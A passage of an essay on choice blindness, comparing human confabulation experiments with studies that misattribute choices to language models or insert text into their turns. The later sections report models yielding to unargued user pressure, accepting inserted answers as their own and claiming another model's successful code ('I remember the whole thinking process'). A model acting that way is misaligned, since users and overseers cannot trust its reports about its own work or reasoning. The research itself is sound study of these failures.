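In one trial, the question was why Lucifer is called the "morning star". The participant chose a response explaining that the planet Venus shines like a bright star in the morning sky and that people came to associate it with the Devil. The page then showed her the other response, which says that Lucifer is a planet and the brightest object in the night sky apart from the moon and the sun. She praised it for giving "specific and accurate information" and cited the remark about the moon and the sun, which appears only in the response she had rejected.

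Cases like this were in the minority. Wu had language models sort all 200 justifications by the response they fitted:

| Justification | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Objects to the swap | 18 | 9.0% |
| Fits the original choice | 69 | 34.5% |
| Fits the response shown | 42 | 21.0% |
| Fits neither in particular ("Good response. I like it") | 71 | 35.5% |

Excluding objections and vague remarks, 111 justifications matched only one of the two responses, and 62% of those matched the one the person had chosen. One participant praised a response for going into detail about what Columbus wanted, which was true of the response she had chosen but not of the one in front of her. Wu calls this implicit detection, but the participant may not have noticed the swap. She could have settled on her reason while comparing the two responses, then typed it after barely glancing at the new page.

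Johansson and colleagues considered whether their participants might have been reporting the reasons for their original choice. They found this unconvincing because so many answers matched the face they had been handed. Some answers fit only that face, as when a participant who had chosen a dark-haired woman said she had picked this one because she loved blondes. The explanation may suit choices between texts better, because comparing two paragraphs takes effort and tends to leave the reader with an argument she could repeat, whereas she can find new things to praise in a face at a glance.

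Wu's numbers are provisional because the paper is a preprint and language models did most of the sorting, with a manual check. Two models agreed perfectly on which participants had objected, but models can make the same mistakes. A second round rechecked only the justifications classed as fitting the response shown, so it could only shrink that group, and it moved 13 of them elsewhere. Wu also didn't sort the justifications from ordinary trials, which would have shown how often people appear to describe the rejected response without a swap.

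The 91% figure is even less reliable as a measure of confabulation, because participants counted as detecting a swap only if they wrote that they had not selected the response shown. Those who merely criticized that response were coded as confabulating, although people would be expected to dislike a response they had just rejected. The 42 justifications that fit only the wrong response are much better evidence of confabulation.

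### From swapped choices to ordinary ones

The argument that people also make up the reasons for their real choices runs as follows:

1. A participant who misses a swap gives a reason for choosing something she rejected.
2. That reason cannot describe what led to her choice, so she must have made it up afterwards.
3. The reasons people give on swapped trials resemble those they give on ordinary trials.
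4. Reasons that resemble each other this closely come from the same process.
5. Therefore people make up their reasons on ordinary trials too.

In their reply to Moore and Haggard, Johansson and colleagues write that their results suggest only that people may sometimes confabulate explanations of some decisions. They treat the idea that ordinary reasons contain "lots of confabulatory elements too" as a hypothesis for further experiments.

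The argument's second step holds for some reasons given on swapped trials, but not all. A reason that fits only the wrong option, such as a love of blondes, cannot describe the original choice. But praise that fits both faces could well describe it, and the Columbus justification almost certainly does.

The conclusion is also weaker than it sounds, because a made-up reason can be right. Someone who knows she is always attracted to dark hair can look at the dark-haired woman on the card, infer that the hair was the reason for her choice, and be correct. If the argument succeeds, it shows that people infer their reasons, but not how often they infer wrongly.

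### Similar words, different causes

The argument depends mostly on its fourth step, which infers a shared process from similar answers. Someone who has seen a film and someone who has only read a review can write the same summary of the plot. Johansson and colleagues themselves mention lies, which are an even closer comparison. In the research they cite, people who tried to tell lies from true statements by the wording did no better than chance, and carefully tuned software was right only 60–65% of the time. Lies and true statements have very different origins, so similar wording is poor evidence that two answers came from the same process.

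A defender of the argument can reply that a single process is the simpler explanation. If people remembered their reasons on ordinary trials and invented them on swapped ones, we would expect them to hesitate on the swapped ones. The researchers looked for hesitation in pauses, hedges and laughter and found none. This makes a shared process more plausible, but people could still recall some reasons, invent others and be equally fluent at both.

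Brain scans might distinguish processes that can't be told apart by the wording of people's explanations. Vogel had 57 people choose between faces in a scanner and silently explain each choice while looking at the face presented as their pick, which was sometimes the one they had rejected. When they missed a swap, their explanations came with more activity in areas that people use to work out what others are thinking and in areas linked to checking memories and to deliberate control. No area was more active during ordinary explanations. Vogel concludes that both kinds of explanation use the same mechanisms, and that explaining a swapped choice takes more effort.

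The scans fit that conclusion, but the extra activity in memory areas could equally mean that people on swapped trials were doing something they normally don't need to do. The comparison shows only where activity differed. Areas for understanding others were more active on swapped trials, but that doesn't show that people used them when they explained their real choices. People also gave their explanations silently, so nobody could check whether they fitted the face on the screen. The scanning study is an unpublished manuscript.

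Moore and Haggard raised a related worry that a swap creates an abnormal situation. A participant holding the wrong card must either accept that her action went wrong or find a new reason that makes it a success, and finding a reason is easier. She doesn't face this problem on an ordinary trial. They suggested that it would be convincing to show the same effect with moral decisions, where people should be harder to fool. Hall and colleagues did so six years later with the reversed survey answers. Their result shows that the effect isn't limited to trivial choices, but a reversed survey answer is as abnormal as a swapped photograph.

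### What a "why" question asks for

People may also answer a different question from the one researchers have in mind. "Why did you choose her?" can be a request for the history of a decision or for what is good about the choice. A friend who asks why you bought a coat probably wants to hear that it is warm. The philosopher Constantine Sandis has argued that research on confabulation fails to distinguish the considerations people act on from the forces that move them to act. If participants take the question as an invitation to defend the option in front of them, a sensible remark about the face on the card is a good answer, even though the researcher learns nothing from it about what caused the choice.

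The 2006 answers give this objection some support. Johansson and colleagues recorded whether each answer gave reasons in the present tense ("she has such a round little nose") or in the past ("I liked her eyes and mouth"). Among the long answers on ordinary trials, 84% contained a present-tense reason for liking the chosen face and 39% a past-tense one. People mostly described the photograph they were looking at, even when it showed the face they had chosen. It is therefore unsurprising that answers on swapped and ordinary trials resemble each other, since people were praising a face in both cases.

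But the objection cannot explain every answer. On swapped trials, 32% of the long answers contained a past-tense reason for liking the face, which is naturally understood as a claim about the decision. "I chose her because I love blondes" is also such a claim, and it is false if the speaker chose the dark-haired woman. The people in the stocking experiment are easier to defend. A person who said the last pair had a finer knit was wrong about the stockings, but she may have accurately reported the impression she acted on, without knowing that the pair's position had caused it.

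### Asking how instead of why

If the question shapes the answer, a different question might help people recall more of their original choice. In *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?* (2013), Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues repeated the face experiment with 30 students. They used the photographs from the 2006 study and gave the students unlimited time to choose. On two of the three swapped trials, they handed over the card and asked for reasons, as the Swedish researchers had done. On the other, they handed over the card face down and began an interview that lasted 17 to 45 minutes.

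The interviewer asked the participant to return to the moment when she first saw the photographs, to hear the question again and to picture the two faces. Without suggesting any answers, he then led her through the decision by asking what happened next, what she looked at first, how she went about looking at it and how she knew she had decided. He never asked why, because Petitmengin and colleagues believe that the word leads people to give justifications instead of describing what happened. She turned over the card only after these questions.

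| | With interview (25 trials) | Without interview (48 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Detected at once | 32% | 10% |
| Clearly identified afterwards without help | 36% | 8% |
| Weaker signs of detection afterwards | 12% | 15% |
| Not detected | 20% | 67% |

People detected 80% of the swaps after an interview and 33% without one, counting every kind of detection. This is a problem for the view that people make up reasons because they retain nothing about the choice that they could report. The interviewed participants had chosen in the same few seconds as everyone else, and most could later tell that the card was wrong.

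It is harder to say how much of the gain comes from asking "how". An interview lasts many times longer than an ordinary answer, and the participant spends it thinking about the face she chose, with no other face in view. Any long conversation that kept the face in mind might have worked nearly as well. The interview also made that trial stand out. Some participants pointed to "when you asked me a lot of questions" before they looked through the photographs for swapped ones, which makes the later identifications less informative. Immediate detection is the fairer measure, and there the gain rests on eight trials with an interview and five without.

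The interviewer also knew which cards were swapped. Petitmengin and colleagues considered using someone who did not know, but decided against it to stay close to the original experiment. They checked that the interviewer had not described the faces, and argue that his wish to help people remember is part of the method. The check answers the objection that he gave the face away, but his manner when he invited the participant to turn over the card could still have led her to expect something unusual.

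Even if a better-controlled study confirmed the result, it would count against only part of the argument about ordinary reasons. Petitmengin and colleagues accept that people are usually unaware of how they decide, and that an unaided answer to "why" is often a rationalization. They reject only the claim that people cannot become aware of the process. *On the possibility and reality of introspection* (Bitbol and Petitmengin, 2013) also defends introspection while granting that individual reports may be flawed when read as complete and objective accounts of a person's mental processes.

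Noticing the swap shows that a participant remembers which face she chose, but she could still be wrong about why she chose it. She may recall looking at the eyes first, for example, and be wrong that they decided her choice. To test her explanation, researchers would need independent evidence of what caused the choice. Nisbett and Wilson sought such evidence when they laid out four identical pairs of stockings.

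## People who hear themselves say a word they did not say

A person's reasons for a choice are hard to check, but a recording shows exactly which word she said. In *Speakers' acceptance of Real-Time Speech Exchange indicates that we use auditory feedback*, Lind, Hall and colleagues (2014) tested whether people know which word they said. While a person was saying one word, the researchers played her a recording of her own voice saying another, and then asked her what she had said.

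Replacing the word a speaker hears herself say is the closest human counterpart to inserting text into a model's turn, because it replaces her own utterance. The deed is the word she spoke, and the record is the sound in her headphones. Unlike a model with an inserted reply, she did say something else, and she has traces of it in the feeling of her mouth moving, the vibration of her voice through her skull, and her memory of what she was trying to say.

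### Saying "green" and hearing "grey"

The participants took a Stroop test, in which people name the colour a word is printed in and ignore the word itself. Lind and colleagues recruited 83 Swedish speakers, most of them students, and had usable data from 78. Each named the colours of 250 words in about ten minutes. They knew that the test would sometimes stop and the question "What did you say?" would appear on the screen.

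To make a swap, the experimenter, hidden in a control room, records the participant saying "grå" (grey) during the test. Later, the word "grey" appears in green letters, and he arms a voice trigger just before she answers. She says "grön" (green), and as soon as the microphone picks up her voice, the software plays the recorded "grå" through her headphones and blocks the live sound. The question then appears. Each participant had four swaps, two in each direction, and also answered the question after four ordinary trials.

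The researchers had to predict what the participant would say so that they could have the right recording ready, but a different answer also had to be believable. The Stroop test meets both needs because people named the wrong colour only about 2% of the time, and reading out the printed word is a natural mistake.

The recording also had to start at almost exactly the moment she spoke. Delays of 30 milliseconds or more can disrupt speech, and people listening for an echo can detect a delay of 5 to 10 milliseconds. Lind and colleagues therefore planned to focus on swaps with a delay of 5 to 20 milliseconds, including the system's own delay of 8. Some swaps fell outside this range because the software had trimmed the recording badly or because a smack of the lips set off the trigger. The headphones played the participant's voice 8 to 10 decibels louder than normal to mask any sound leaking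 in from outside.

### What the speakers noticed

After the test, an interviewer questioned each participant much as in the face study and revealed the trick at the end. The researchers counted even vague confusion, or a suspicion that a participant mentioned only after the reveal, as a "possible" detection.

The researchers planned 312 swaps, but they had to abort 16 and discarded 12 in which the participant named the wrong colour. They also discarded the 129 that came after a participant's first detection, as Johansson and colleagues did in one analysis of the face study. Of the remaining 155 swaps, participants detected 32% of those inside the timing window and 55.5% of those outside it. Very few of the detections inside the window were certain.

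Participants answered "What did you say?" correctly after 99.4% of ordinary trials. After the 91 swaps they had not detected, their answers were quite different:

| Response | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reported the word they had heard | 35 | 38.5% |
| Corrected themselves, as in "I mean green" | 15 | 16.5% |
| Named the right colour, but later said they had been correcting a mistake | 27 | 29.7% |
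| Named the right colour, with no clear sign of what they believed | 14 | 15.4% |

Lind and colleagues add up the first three rows and conclude that participants took the inserted word as their own in 85% of undetected swaps, or about half of the 155 swaps they analysed. The third row is the weakest evidence, because those participants gave the right answer at the time and described it as a correction only in the interview. Without that row, the 85% falls to 55%.

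### Comparing and inferring

The experiment is relevant to two accounts of the sense of agency, the feeling that you are the one doing something. *Auditory feedback of one's own voice is used for high-level semantic monitoring* (Lind, Hall and colleagues, 2014) describes how both accounts apply to speech.

In the comparator account, a speaker decides on a message and then turns it into mouth movements. Her brain predicts how the word should feel and sound, and compares this prediction with what she feels and hears. She experiences the word as her own if they match, and as someone else's if they differ greatly. In the inferential account, which draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett and the linguist Per Linell, she often starts with only a rough idea of what she will say. Several wordings compete, and she learns which one she said and what it meant partly by listening to herself.

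In the trial where the word "grey" appears in green letters, the participant intends to say "green". On the comparator account, her brain predicts the sound of that word. Her mouth movements match the prediction, but she hears "grey" in her headphones. As Lind and colleagues read the account, she should recognize from this mismatch that "grey" came from somewhere else, so she should notice the swap and answer "green".

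On the inferential account, she works out what she said from all the evidence she has. The feeling in her mouth and her memory of the letters' colour favour "green", while the sound favours "grey". She knows people sometimes read out the printed word in this test, and she has no reason to doubt that the voice in her headphones is her own. If she trusts the sound enough, she will conclude that she said "grey" by mistake.

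The inferential account predicts that people will reject an inserted word that makes no sense as an answer. Lind and colleagues give the example of someone who names a picture of a cat and hears herself say "mat". Both accounts predict that she will notice, so the experiment needed a believable mistake to distinguish between the accounts.

The results fit the inferential account better, but they don't rule out comparison. Comparator theories also explain how speakers catch their own slips, and in those cases a speaker who detects a mismatch concludes that she said the wrong word. A participant who hears "grey" and immediately says "no, green" has noticed a mismatch and blamed it on herself. She may have noticed it by comparing the sound with what she intended to say, or by remembering the colour of the letters. The results count most clearly against the idea that noticing a mismatch is enough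 for a speaker to recognise that a word isn't hers.

There is also good evidence that the brain predicts the sound of speech. When experimenters shift the pitch of a speaker's voice in her headphones, she tends to shift her pitch the other way. The auditory cortex also responds less to a speaker's own unaltered voice than to a distorted version. Lind and colleagues accept these findings but doubt that the same mechanism checks what a word means. They also note that people who go deaf as adults can keep speaking intelligibly for a long time, so speech can't depend entirely on hearing it.

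### The dispute over attention and sound

Meekings and colleagues published a critical commentary in 2015. Lind, Hall and colleagues replied to its three objections the same year in *Auditory feedback is used for self comprehension*.

First, the critics put the excluded swaps back into the calculation and got a detection rate of 73%. They argued that if most people notice the swap, hearing is unlikely to be the main way speakers know what they have said. But their figure matches the share of all 284 usable swaps in which participants did not clearly accept the inserted word, a broader category than detection. Even if participants had detected all 129 excluded swaps, the detection rate would be 68%.

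Lind and colleagues reply that they wanted to know how people monitor their speech when they aren't looking for swaps. They add that neither account predicts that people will accept a word that arrives noticeably early or late. The fairest figure in their reply counts only the first swap each participant heard, so it requires neither exclusion. Participants detected 38% of these swaps, although half were badly timed.

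The second objection is that the inserted word may have distracted speakers rather than serving as feedback from their own voice. A speaker normally hears her voice partly through the bones of her skull, and a recording played through headphones sounds different and seems to come from a different place. Lind and colleagues answer that a more realistic voice would only have made the swap more convincing. They are also "happy to conclude" that speakers may use another person's voice as feedback in the same way if what it says is plausible enough.

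That answer supports the inferential account, but it also means the experiment showed less than it seemed to. There was no comparison in which participants heard a stranger say the word, so the results can't establish that the sound of one's own voice matters. The choice of words also limits the results. "Grå" and "grön" begin with the same two consonants, so saying one feels much like saying the other. A speaker might more easily notice a swap between words that feel different to say.

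Finally, Meekings and colleagues doubted that a Stroop test resembles ordinary speech. Participants have to suppress the printed word to name the colour, and this effort may leave them less able to monitor what they say. Lind and colleagues think the test makes monitoring unusually easy, because participants are paying attention to their performance, there is one correct answer, they have just seen it on the screen, and they have got nearly every earlier trial right.

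Both arguments are reasonable, and the experiment doesn't show which is right. The inserted word was always the one printed on the screen, so the participant had just read "grey" when she heard it. She may have reported "grey" partly because she was already thinking of it. Inserting a third colour would help separate the effect of reading a word from that of hearing it.

### Feeling that you meant it

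Lind and colleagues asked people what they had said, whereas the psychologists Wegner and Wheatley, in *Apparent Mental Causation* (1999), asked people how much they had intended something to happen. They argue that people infer that a thought caused an action, rather than perceiving it directly. People make this inference when the thought came just before the action (priority), the thought matched the action (consistency), and nothing else seemed to have caused the action (exclusivity).

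To test the first condition, the researchers had 51 students each sit across from a confederate, an assistant posing as another participant. The two rested their fingers on a small board mounted on a computer mouse and moved a cursor in slow circles over a picture of about fifty toys. Roughly every 30 seconds, the student heard music, the signal to stop the cursor. She then marked a point on a line from "I allowed the stop to happen" to "I intended to make the stop", and the researchers converted her mark to a score from 0 to 100.

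She also heard words through her headphones, supposedly as a distraction. On four trials, the confederate had secret instructions to force the cursor to stop on a particular toy, such as a swan. The student heard "swan" 30 seconds, 5 seconds or 1 second before the stop, or 1 second after it. On the other trials, the confederate let her choose where to stop.

Students gave the forced stops an average rating of 52%, close to the 56% they gave the stops they made freely. Ratings were higher when the word came 1 or 5 seconds before the stop than when it came 30 seconds before or 1 second after. Wegner and Wheatley conclude that people can feel they willed an action that someone else performed. On the free trials, hearing a word did not make students steer towards the object it named, so they probably hadn't helped to cause the forced stops.

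The philosopher Nahmias (2005), in *Agency, authorship, and illusion*, objects that the effect is too small to support this conclusion. A well-timed word raised the ratings from about 45% to about 60%, which is far from a clear feeling of having intended the stop. The similar ratings for free and forced stops could mean either that the illusion was nearly as strong as the real experience or that the scale measured intention poorly. The low end of the scale did not let students say that the other person had made the stop.

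Reimer (2020), in *Against the Illusory Will Hypothesis*, adds that the students really were moving the board. Two people who move something together keep adjusting to each other, so a student could easily have misjudged how much her hand contributed. That mistake about the effect of her push wouldn't show that she had mistaken a thought for a cause.

The data are also sparse. The confederate could not always force the stop, so each of the four timings had usable ratings from only 27 to 40 students, and only eight students had usable ratings for all four. The effect of timing was statistically significant, but not by a wide margin.

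People also make the opposite mistake and partly credit someone else with answers they produced themselves. Wegner and Wheatley describe experiments by Wegner and Valerie Fuller in which a confederate rested her fingers on top of a student's, over keys marked "yes" and "no". The student tried to sense the confederate's muscle movements and answer easy questions for her. The confederate heard no questions and made no relevant movements, yet students answered 87% of the questions correctly and gave her 37% of the credit for the answers.

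Inferring agency from thoughts and outcomes may not be enough to produce a normal sense of it. Nahmias cites Oliver Sacks's patient Christina, who lost the sense of where her body was. She learned to move by watching her limbs, so her intentions preceded and matched the movements she saw, but she still described herself as "disembodied". This is one extreme case, but it suggests that thoughts and sight can't fully replace bodily feedback.

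### "I said it" and "I meant it"

The speech experiment mainly concerns the claim "I said it". A participant who answered "grey" wrongly claimed to have said that word, most likely because the record had been altered. She was not necessarily claiming to have meant it, since the task was to name the colour and, as far as she knew, "grey" was a mistake.

By Lind and colleagues' classification, participants in 42 of the 91 undetected swaps believed they had said the inserted word but gave or insisted on the right colour. They accepted the word as theirs but treated it as an error, which they could not have done if they had learned what they meant from the sound alone.

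The experiment shows that hearing can change a speaker's belief about which word she said, but it can't show that hearing changes her belief about what she meant, because the letters on the screen determined what she was supposed to mean. This is a problem for the broader claim that speakers use hearing to work out the meaning of what they say. Ordinary conversation has no such standard. Lind and colleagues expect people to accept inserted words there too, but acknowledge that they don't know how far their results carry over.

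Wegner and Wheatley's results, if they hold up, suggest that whether people say they meant an act depends partly on what was in their minds just before it. Wegner and Wheatley changed the timing of the thought and left the outcome alone, much as Lindsey planted a concept in a language model before asking whether it had meant a word. A direct test in people would insert a word into free conversation, where no answer is marked as correct, and ask the speaker what she said and whether she meant to say it.

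## Language models confronted with a choice they did not make

Researchers have confronted language models with a wrong choice either by misattribution, where the user misstates what the model chose, or by inserting a different answer into the model's own turn. Only insertion falsifies the record, as the card trick does. Misattribution is more like handing a participant the photograph she picked and telling her she picked the other one.

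### Told that it chose the other response

The model experiments in *Aligning to Illusions* use misattribution. Wu took 200 pairs of chatbot responses from a public collection in which human annotators had marked the better response in each pair. A model chose between Response A and Response B and explained its choice. Suppose it chose B. In the misattribution condition, the user replied, "Great, so you preferred Response A", and asked it to elaborate. In the control condition, the user gave the same reply but correctly named Response B. In the pressure condition, the user acknowledged that the model had chosen B, but said that A was much better and that the model should reconsider.

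The study tested fifteen models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Command-A, DeepSeek-V3 and R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Maverick and Scout, Mistral Large and Small 24B, Qwen 2.5 72B, and Qwen3-235B and 32B. Nine of them accepted at most 1.5% of the misattributions. The other six accepted between 4.1% and 33.0%.

When a model accepts a misattributed choice, its response can look very much like choice blindness. In a pilot study, DeepSeek-V3 caught 99 of 100 misattributions, but Wu prints a case where it accepted one. The model had chosen Response B for steering the discussion towards practical steps, and had called Response A unhelpful, repetitive and vague. The user then congratulated it on preferring A and asked what made A stronger. The model answered "Choice: A", praised A for directly addressing the request for specific information, and criticized B for introducing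 a confusing tangent.

A person who explains the wrong photograph has no record of her choice in front of her, whereas DeepSeek-V3's verdict was still in the conversation, a few lines earlier. A model can reject the user's claim just by rereading the conversation, as could anyone else who read it. The nine models' nearly consistent rejection of the claim therefore shows that they can look up an answer, but not that they retain anything from choosing it. Wu makes the same point about them.

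Acceptance is also hard to interpret. The user asked for the strengths of Response A, and a model can list them as a debater would, without taking any view about which response it chose earlier. DeepSeek-V3 also restated its choice as A, which plainly contradicts its original choice.

### When the model gave no reasons

Wu also ran a version in which the model's first turn contained only its choice, with no explanation. DeepSeek-R1 accepted 51.7% of misattributions in this version, compared with 1.5% when its explanation was included. The abstract describes a general surge from near zero to over 50%, but the rise was statistically significant in only four of the fifteen models. One model showed the opposite pattern, and six rejected nearly all misattributions in both versions.

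According to Wu, some models compare the user's claim with their own written reasons, while others go back to the two responses. Both would be forms of rereading. Even the bare version left the chosen letter in the conversation, so a shorter true record remained. A paragraph explaining why B is better is much harder to overlook than a single letter, and it also contains several statements the model would have to take back. DeepSeek-R1's result is therefore better evidence of how prominent a record has to be than of what happens when the record is false.

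### Giving way to pressure

Models that corrected the user's false statement usually gave in when the user simply disagreed. In this pressure condition, the median model abandoned its choice in 91.4% of trials. The figure covers thirteen models and excludes DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B, because a coding error mixed misattribution into their pressure trials.

A model that gives way here has not said anything false about the past. The user described its choice correctly, and the model can agree that it chose B while now preferring A. It still claims "I did it" but no longer claims "I stand by it". The user offered no argument for A, so the model had little reason to change its mind. This is a failure of steadiness, but the models could still say what they had chosen.

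Wu reports that models accepted misattributions more readily when their first preference was weak. That would match findings that people miss more reversals of opinions they hold weakly. However, Wu counted a preference as "strong" if it agreed with the human annotators' label and "weak" if it didn't, and a model can be confident in a choice that the annotators would not have made. The labels are also a poor standard, since the participants in the human experiment agreed with them on only 56.1% of pairs.

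The result has a simpler explanation. Whenever a model had picked the response the annotators rejected, the user falsely told it that it had picked the one the annotators preferred, which was probably easier to defend. Researchers could measure how firmly a model holds a preference by asking it the same question several times or by reading the probability it gives each option.

### An answer that someone else wrote

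Wang and colleagues did ask each question repeatedly. They ended up with 1,527 everyday either-or questions written by GPT-5, leaving out politics, moral dilemmas and anything with a correct answer. A model might reject an inserted answer on those subjects because it is offensive or wrong, without noticing that it was inserted. Claude Opus 4.5 answered fewer than half of the questions (652) the same way in all seven rewordings, so the results apply to the preferences on which a model is unusually consistent.

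Eight models allowed insertions and had enough stable preferences: Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3. The researchers inserted part of the reasoning, the opening of the answer or a whole earlier reply, arguing either for or against the model's preference. In the main tests, they had the same model write the text in a separate conversation, where they told it to argue for one of the options, so the style was fairly close to its own.

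The follow-up question about authorship allowed only an immediate "me" or "not me". The table gives the results for Claude Opus 4.5 when the insertion argued against its preference.

| Text inserted | Answered "not me" | Returned to its preference but answered "me" | Followed the insertion but answered "not me" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the reasoning | 34% | 25% | 11% |
| Opening of the answer | 35% | 12% | 28% |
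| Whole earlier reply | 9% | 28% | 4% |

The model never answered "not me" about a conversation that nobody had altered. This matters because a model could catch every insertion by always answering "not me". Wang and colleagues therefore report balanced accuracy, the average of two rates: how often the model recognizes inserted text, and how often it recognizes its own. For whole earlier replies, the sum is

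(9% + 100%) / 2 = 54.5%.

A model that always answered "me" would score (0% + 100%) / 2 = 50%. Claude Opus 4.5 scored only slightly higher, at 54.5%, because it missed most insertions, but it was not guessing, since it was right whenever it answered "not me". The same calculation gives about 67% for the other two kinds of insertion.

The figure for inserted reasoning needs a caveat because the researchers could not write into the Claude models' hidden reasoning and instead put a visible block marked as thinking at the start of the answer. Claude Opus 4.5 seldom produces such a block for a casual question, so the insertion is easier to spot.

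Detection also differed greatly between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught 89% of inserted reasoning and 66% of inserted openings, and wrongly flagged at most 4% of unaltered conversations. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3 almost never answered "not me".

### Returning to the old preference

When the researchers inserted reasoning against Claude Opus 4.5's preference, the model resisted in 48.6% of trials, either returning to its preference or at least backing away from the inserted one. In the rest, it went along with text that argued for an option it had turned down seven times out of seven.

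Inserting a whole earlier reply is a cleaner test of this, because the model doesn't have to finish somebody else's sentence and instead answers a new question from the user asking for one final answer. Across the cases in the table, Claude Opus 4.5 resisted about a third of these replies and adopted the inserted preference in the rest. Changing only the record was enough to change the model's stated preference, at least on low-stakes questions such as indie or blockbuster games.

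A model that is good at detecting insertions is not necessarily good at resisting them. Balanced accuracy and the rate of resistance were almost uncorrelated across all models, kinds of insertion and directions (*r* = 0.08). But this correlation compares overall rates, and detection and resistance can still be related within a single model. Claude Opus 4.5 both detected and resisted inserted reasoning in about 24% of trials, compared with about 17% expected if the two were unrelated.

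Part of that overlap may arise because the model is asked about authorship after it has given its final answer. If it has returned to indie games, the conversation now contains an argument for blockbusters followed by a vote for indie games. The model can take this contradiction as a sign of tampering, in which case its resistance would have created the evidence it used to detect the tampering.

Resistance depends most on whether the insertion opposes the model's preference. In all eight models, an opposing insertion raised the odds of resistance, by a factor of between 6.5 and 32.4. One would expect this almost by definition, since a model has no reason to back away from text that argues for what it already prefers. It also means a model can resist without suspecting anything, because the question is still in the conversation and whatever made the model prefer indie games the first time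 can do so again.

The strength of the preference matters here too. Wang and colleagues measured it by how consistently Claude Opus 4.5 had answered a question across the seven attempts, which is a better measure than agreement with a human label. They brought back questions it had answered less consistently and found that the more consistent its answers had been, the more often it resisted an insertion. The rate at which it detected insertions stayed about the same.

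### Taking the blame for inserted text

When Claude Opus 4.5 returned to its preference, it often treated the inserted answer as its own earlier opinion. In one example, which the researchers picked because it was striking, they had inserted a reply in favour of open-plan offices. When asked for a final answer, the model chose a private nook and added, "My first answer leaned toward what sounds good socially." The model was explaining an answer it never gave, and nothing in the inserted reply suggested that explanation.

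This pattern was stronger with more serious questions. Wang and colleagues assembled 331 questions about ethics and about statements such as whether the model would prioritize its own power. With inserted reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5's resistance rose from 48.7% to 86.8%, while its balanced accuracy fell from 67.2% to 52.7%. Almost none of the 493 replies in which it resisted described the earlier text as someone else's. In one case, the inserted reply condemned a user for waking her niece for school. The model reversed the verdict and said its first response had been "overthinking it to an absurd degree".

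People who corrected a reversed survey answer said much the same when they assumed they had misread the question. In both cases the speaker rejects the answer but accepts having given it. Accepting authorship is also a sensible default for a model, because in ordinary use it nearly always did write the text in its turns.

### What gives an insertion away

The researchers let Claude Opus 4.5 reason about authorship and had another model sort the clues Claude mentioned in 2,322 cases where it suspected tampering. For inserted reasoning, Claude cited the unusual structure, chiefly the visible thinking block, in 97% of its explanations. For inserted openings, it cited a voice unlike its own in 77%. For whole earlier replies, it cited the voice in 69% and a contradiction within the conversation in 50%.

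These are a model's own accounts of how it reached a judgement, so they may also be confabulated. Some of them suggest this. For example, the model disowned a reply that preferred chewy sweets on the grounds that it has no experience of taste, but its genuine answer to a question about drinking vessels praised how a ceramic mug "feels in your hands".

It is more reliable to change the text and see how the answers change. Wang and colleagues had other models reword the insertions without altering the argument. Rewording multiplied the odds of a "not me" answer by about 5 for Claude Opus 4.5, 6 for Sonnet 4.5 and 23 for Haiku 4.5. It made no difference for Gemini 3 Flash, which responded more to whether the insertion opposed its preference. Rewording had only small and inconsistent effects on resistance. For the Claude models, then, style mainly affects whether they disown the text, while preference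 mainly affects whether they follow it.

The researchers also made the insertions harder to spot by giving the writer of the insertions five of the model's real answers to imitate. Claude Opus 4.5's detection rates fell from 34%, 35% and 9% to 6%, 0% and 0%. The insertions still argued for the option it had consistently rejected, so it should still have noticed the mismatch if it had been comparing the text with what it would have said, but it hardly ever answered "not me". A forced, immediate answer may not reveal everything a model could report, and testing directly for such a comparison requires intervening on the model's internal states.

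At the other extreme, the researchers rewrote the insertions in pirate talk, in capitals with strings of exclamation marks, or in the babyish spelling of some internet forums. Claude Sonnet 4.5 disowned nearly all of them. Gemma 3 27B disowned 1% of the insertions in capitals but 96% of those in babyish spelling, so it can respond to style even though it usually fails to detect insertions. DeepSeek V3 answered "me" to all of its pirate insertions and to more than 90% of those in babyish spelling. A model like that may be answering "me" regardless of what the text looks like.

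When models judge whether they wrote a text, they can rely on clues that have nothing to do with who wrote it. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues showed models long records of programming work, some produced by the model itself and some by others. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim the work if it had succeeded. Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed a bug fix by Claude Sonnet 4.5 that had passed its test, and added, "I remember the whole thinking process." Claude Opus 4.6 instead disowned almost everything, including most of its own successful work.

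Formatting misled the models too. The researchers' software had attached tags to GPT-5.2's messages that the models could see but people using the normal viewer could not. Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes cited these tags as evidence that the messages were not its own. Removing the tags shifted its answers about chat conversations by 24 percentage points. A model that correctly denies writing a message because of such tags has read closely, but its answer is not evidence of whether it recognizes its own work.

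### The wording of the question

In the standard question, the researchers told the model that someone might have inserted text and described this as an attack. When they asked only whether it had written every word of its earlier turns, Claude Opus 4.5 detected fewer insertions of every kind. Letting it reason first raised its balanced accuracy for inserted reasoning that opposed its preference from 72% in that comparison to 96%. Describing how insertions work and listing signs to look for raised it to 86%. For whole earlier replies, these two versions of the question raised balanced accuracy from near chance to about 70%.

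Balanced accuracy also counts false alarms, so the improvement can't come merely from a greater readiness to answer "not me". The model had usable evidence that it did not draw on when it had to answer at once. That evidence need not be private to the model, though. Reasoning lets a model compare the style and content of different passages, as an outside reader would, and the list of signs indicates which comparisons to make.

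A warning at the start of the conversation had a similar effect, raising detection by 24 to 28 percentage points and resistance by 17 to 45. It also made the model more likely to abandon a genuine earlier reply, which happened in 12% of trials with a warning and 1% without one.

More explicit questions do not always help. Wang and colleagues found opposite effects in two of the newest models they tested. With the programming records, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80% when asked plainly whether it had produced the messages, and 52% when asked to reason about a possible attack. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 54% and 78% on the same two questions. Because these are consecutive versions, results for either are probably a poor guide to later ones.

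Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) tested ten openly available models in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* They likewise found that models sometimes say they intended text that was inserted, and that the wording of the question changes the answer.

### When nobody asks

In the experiments described so far, the models had to answer a question about authorship. Wang and colleagues also replaced one assistant message in each of 198 conversations, drawing the replacements from several sources, and asked 14 models to continue as normal. Each model mentioned tampering in fewer than 1% of its replies.

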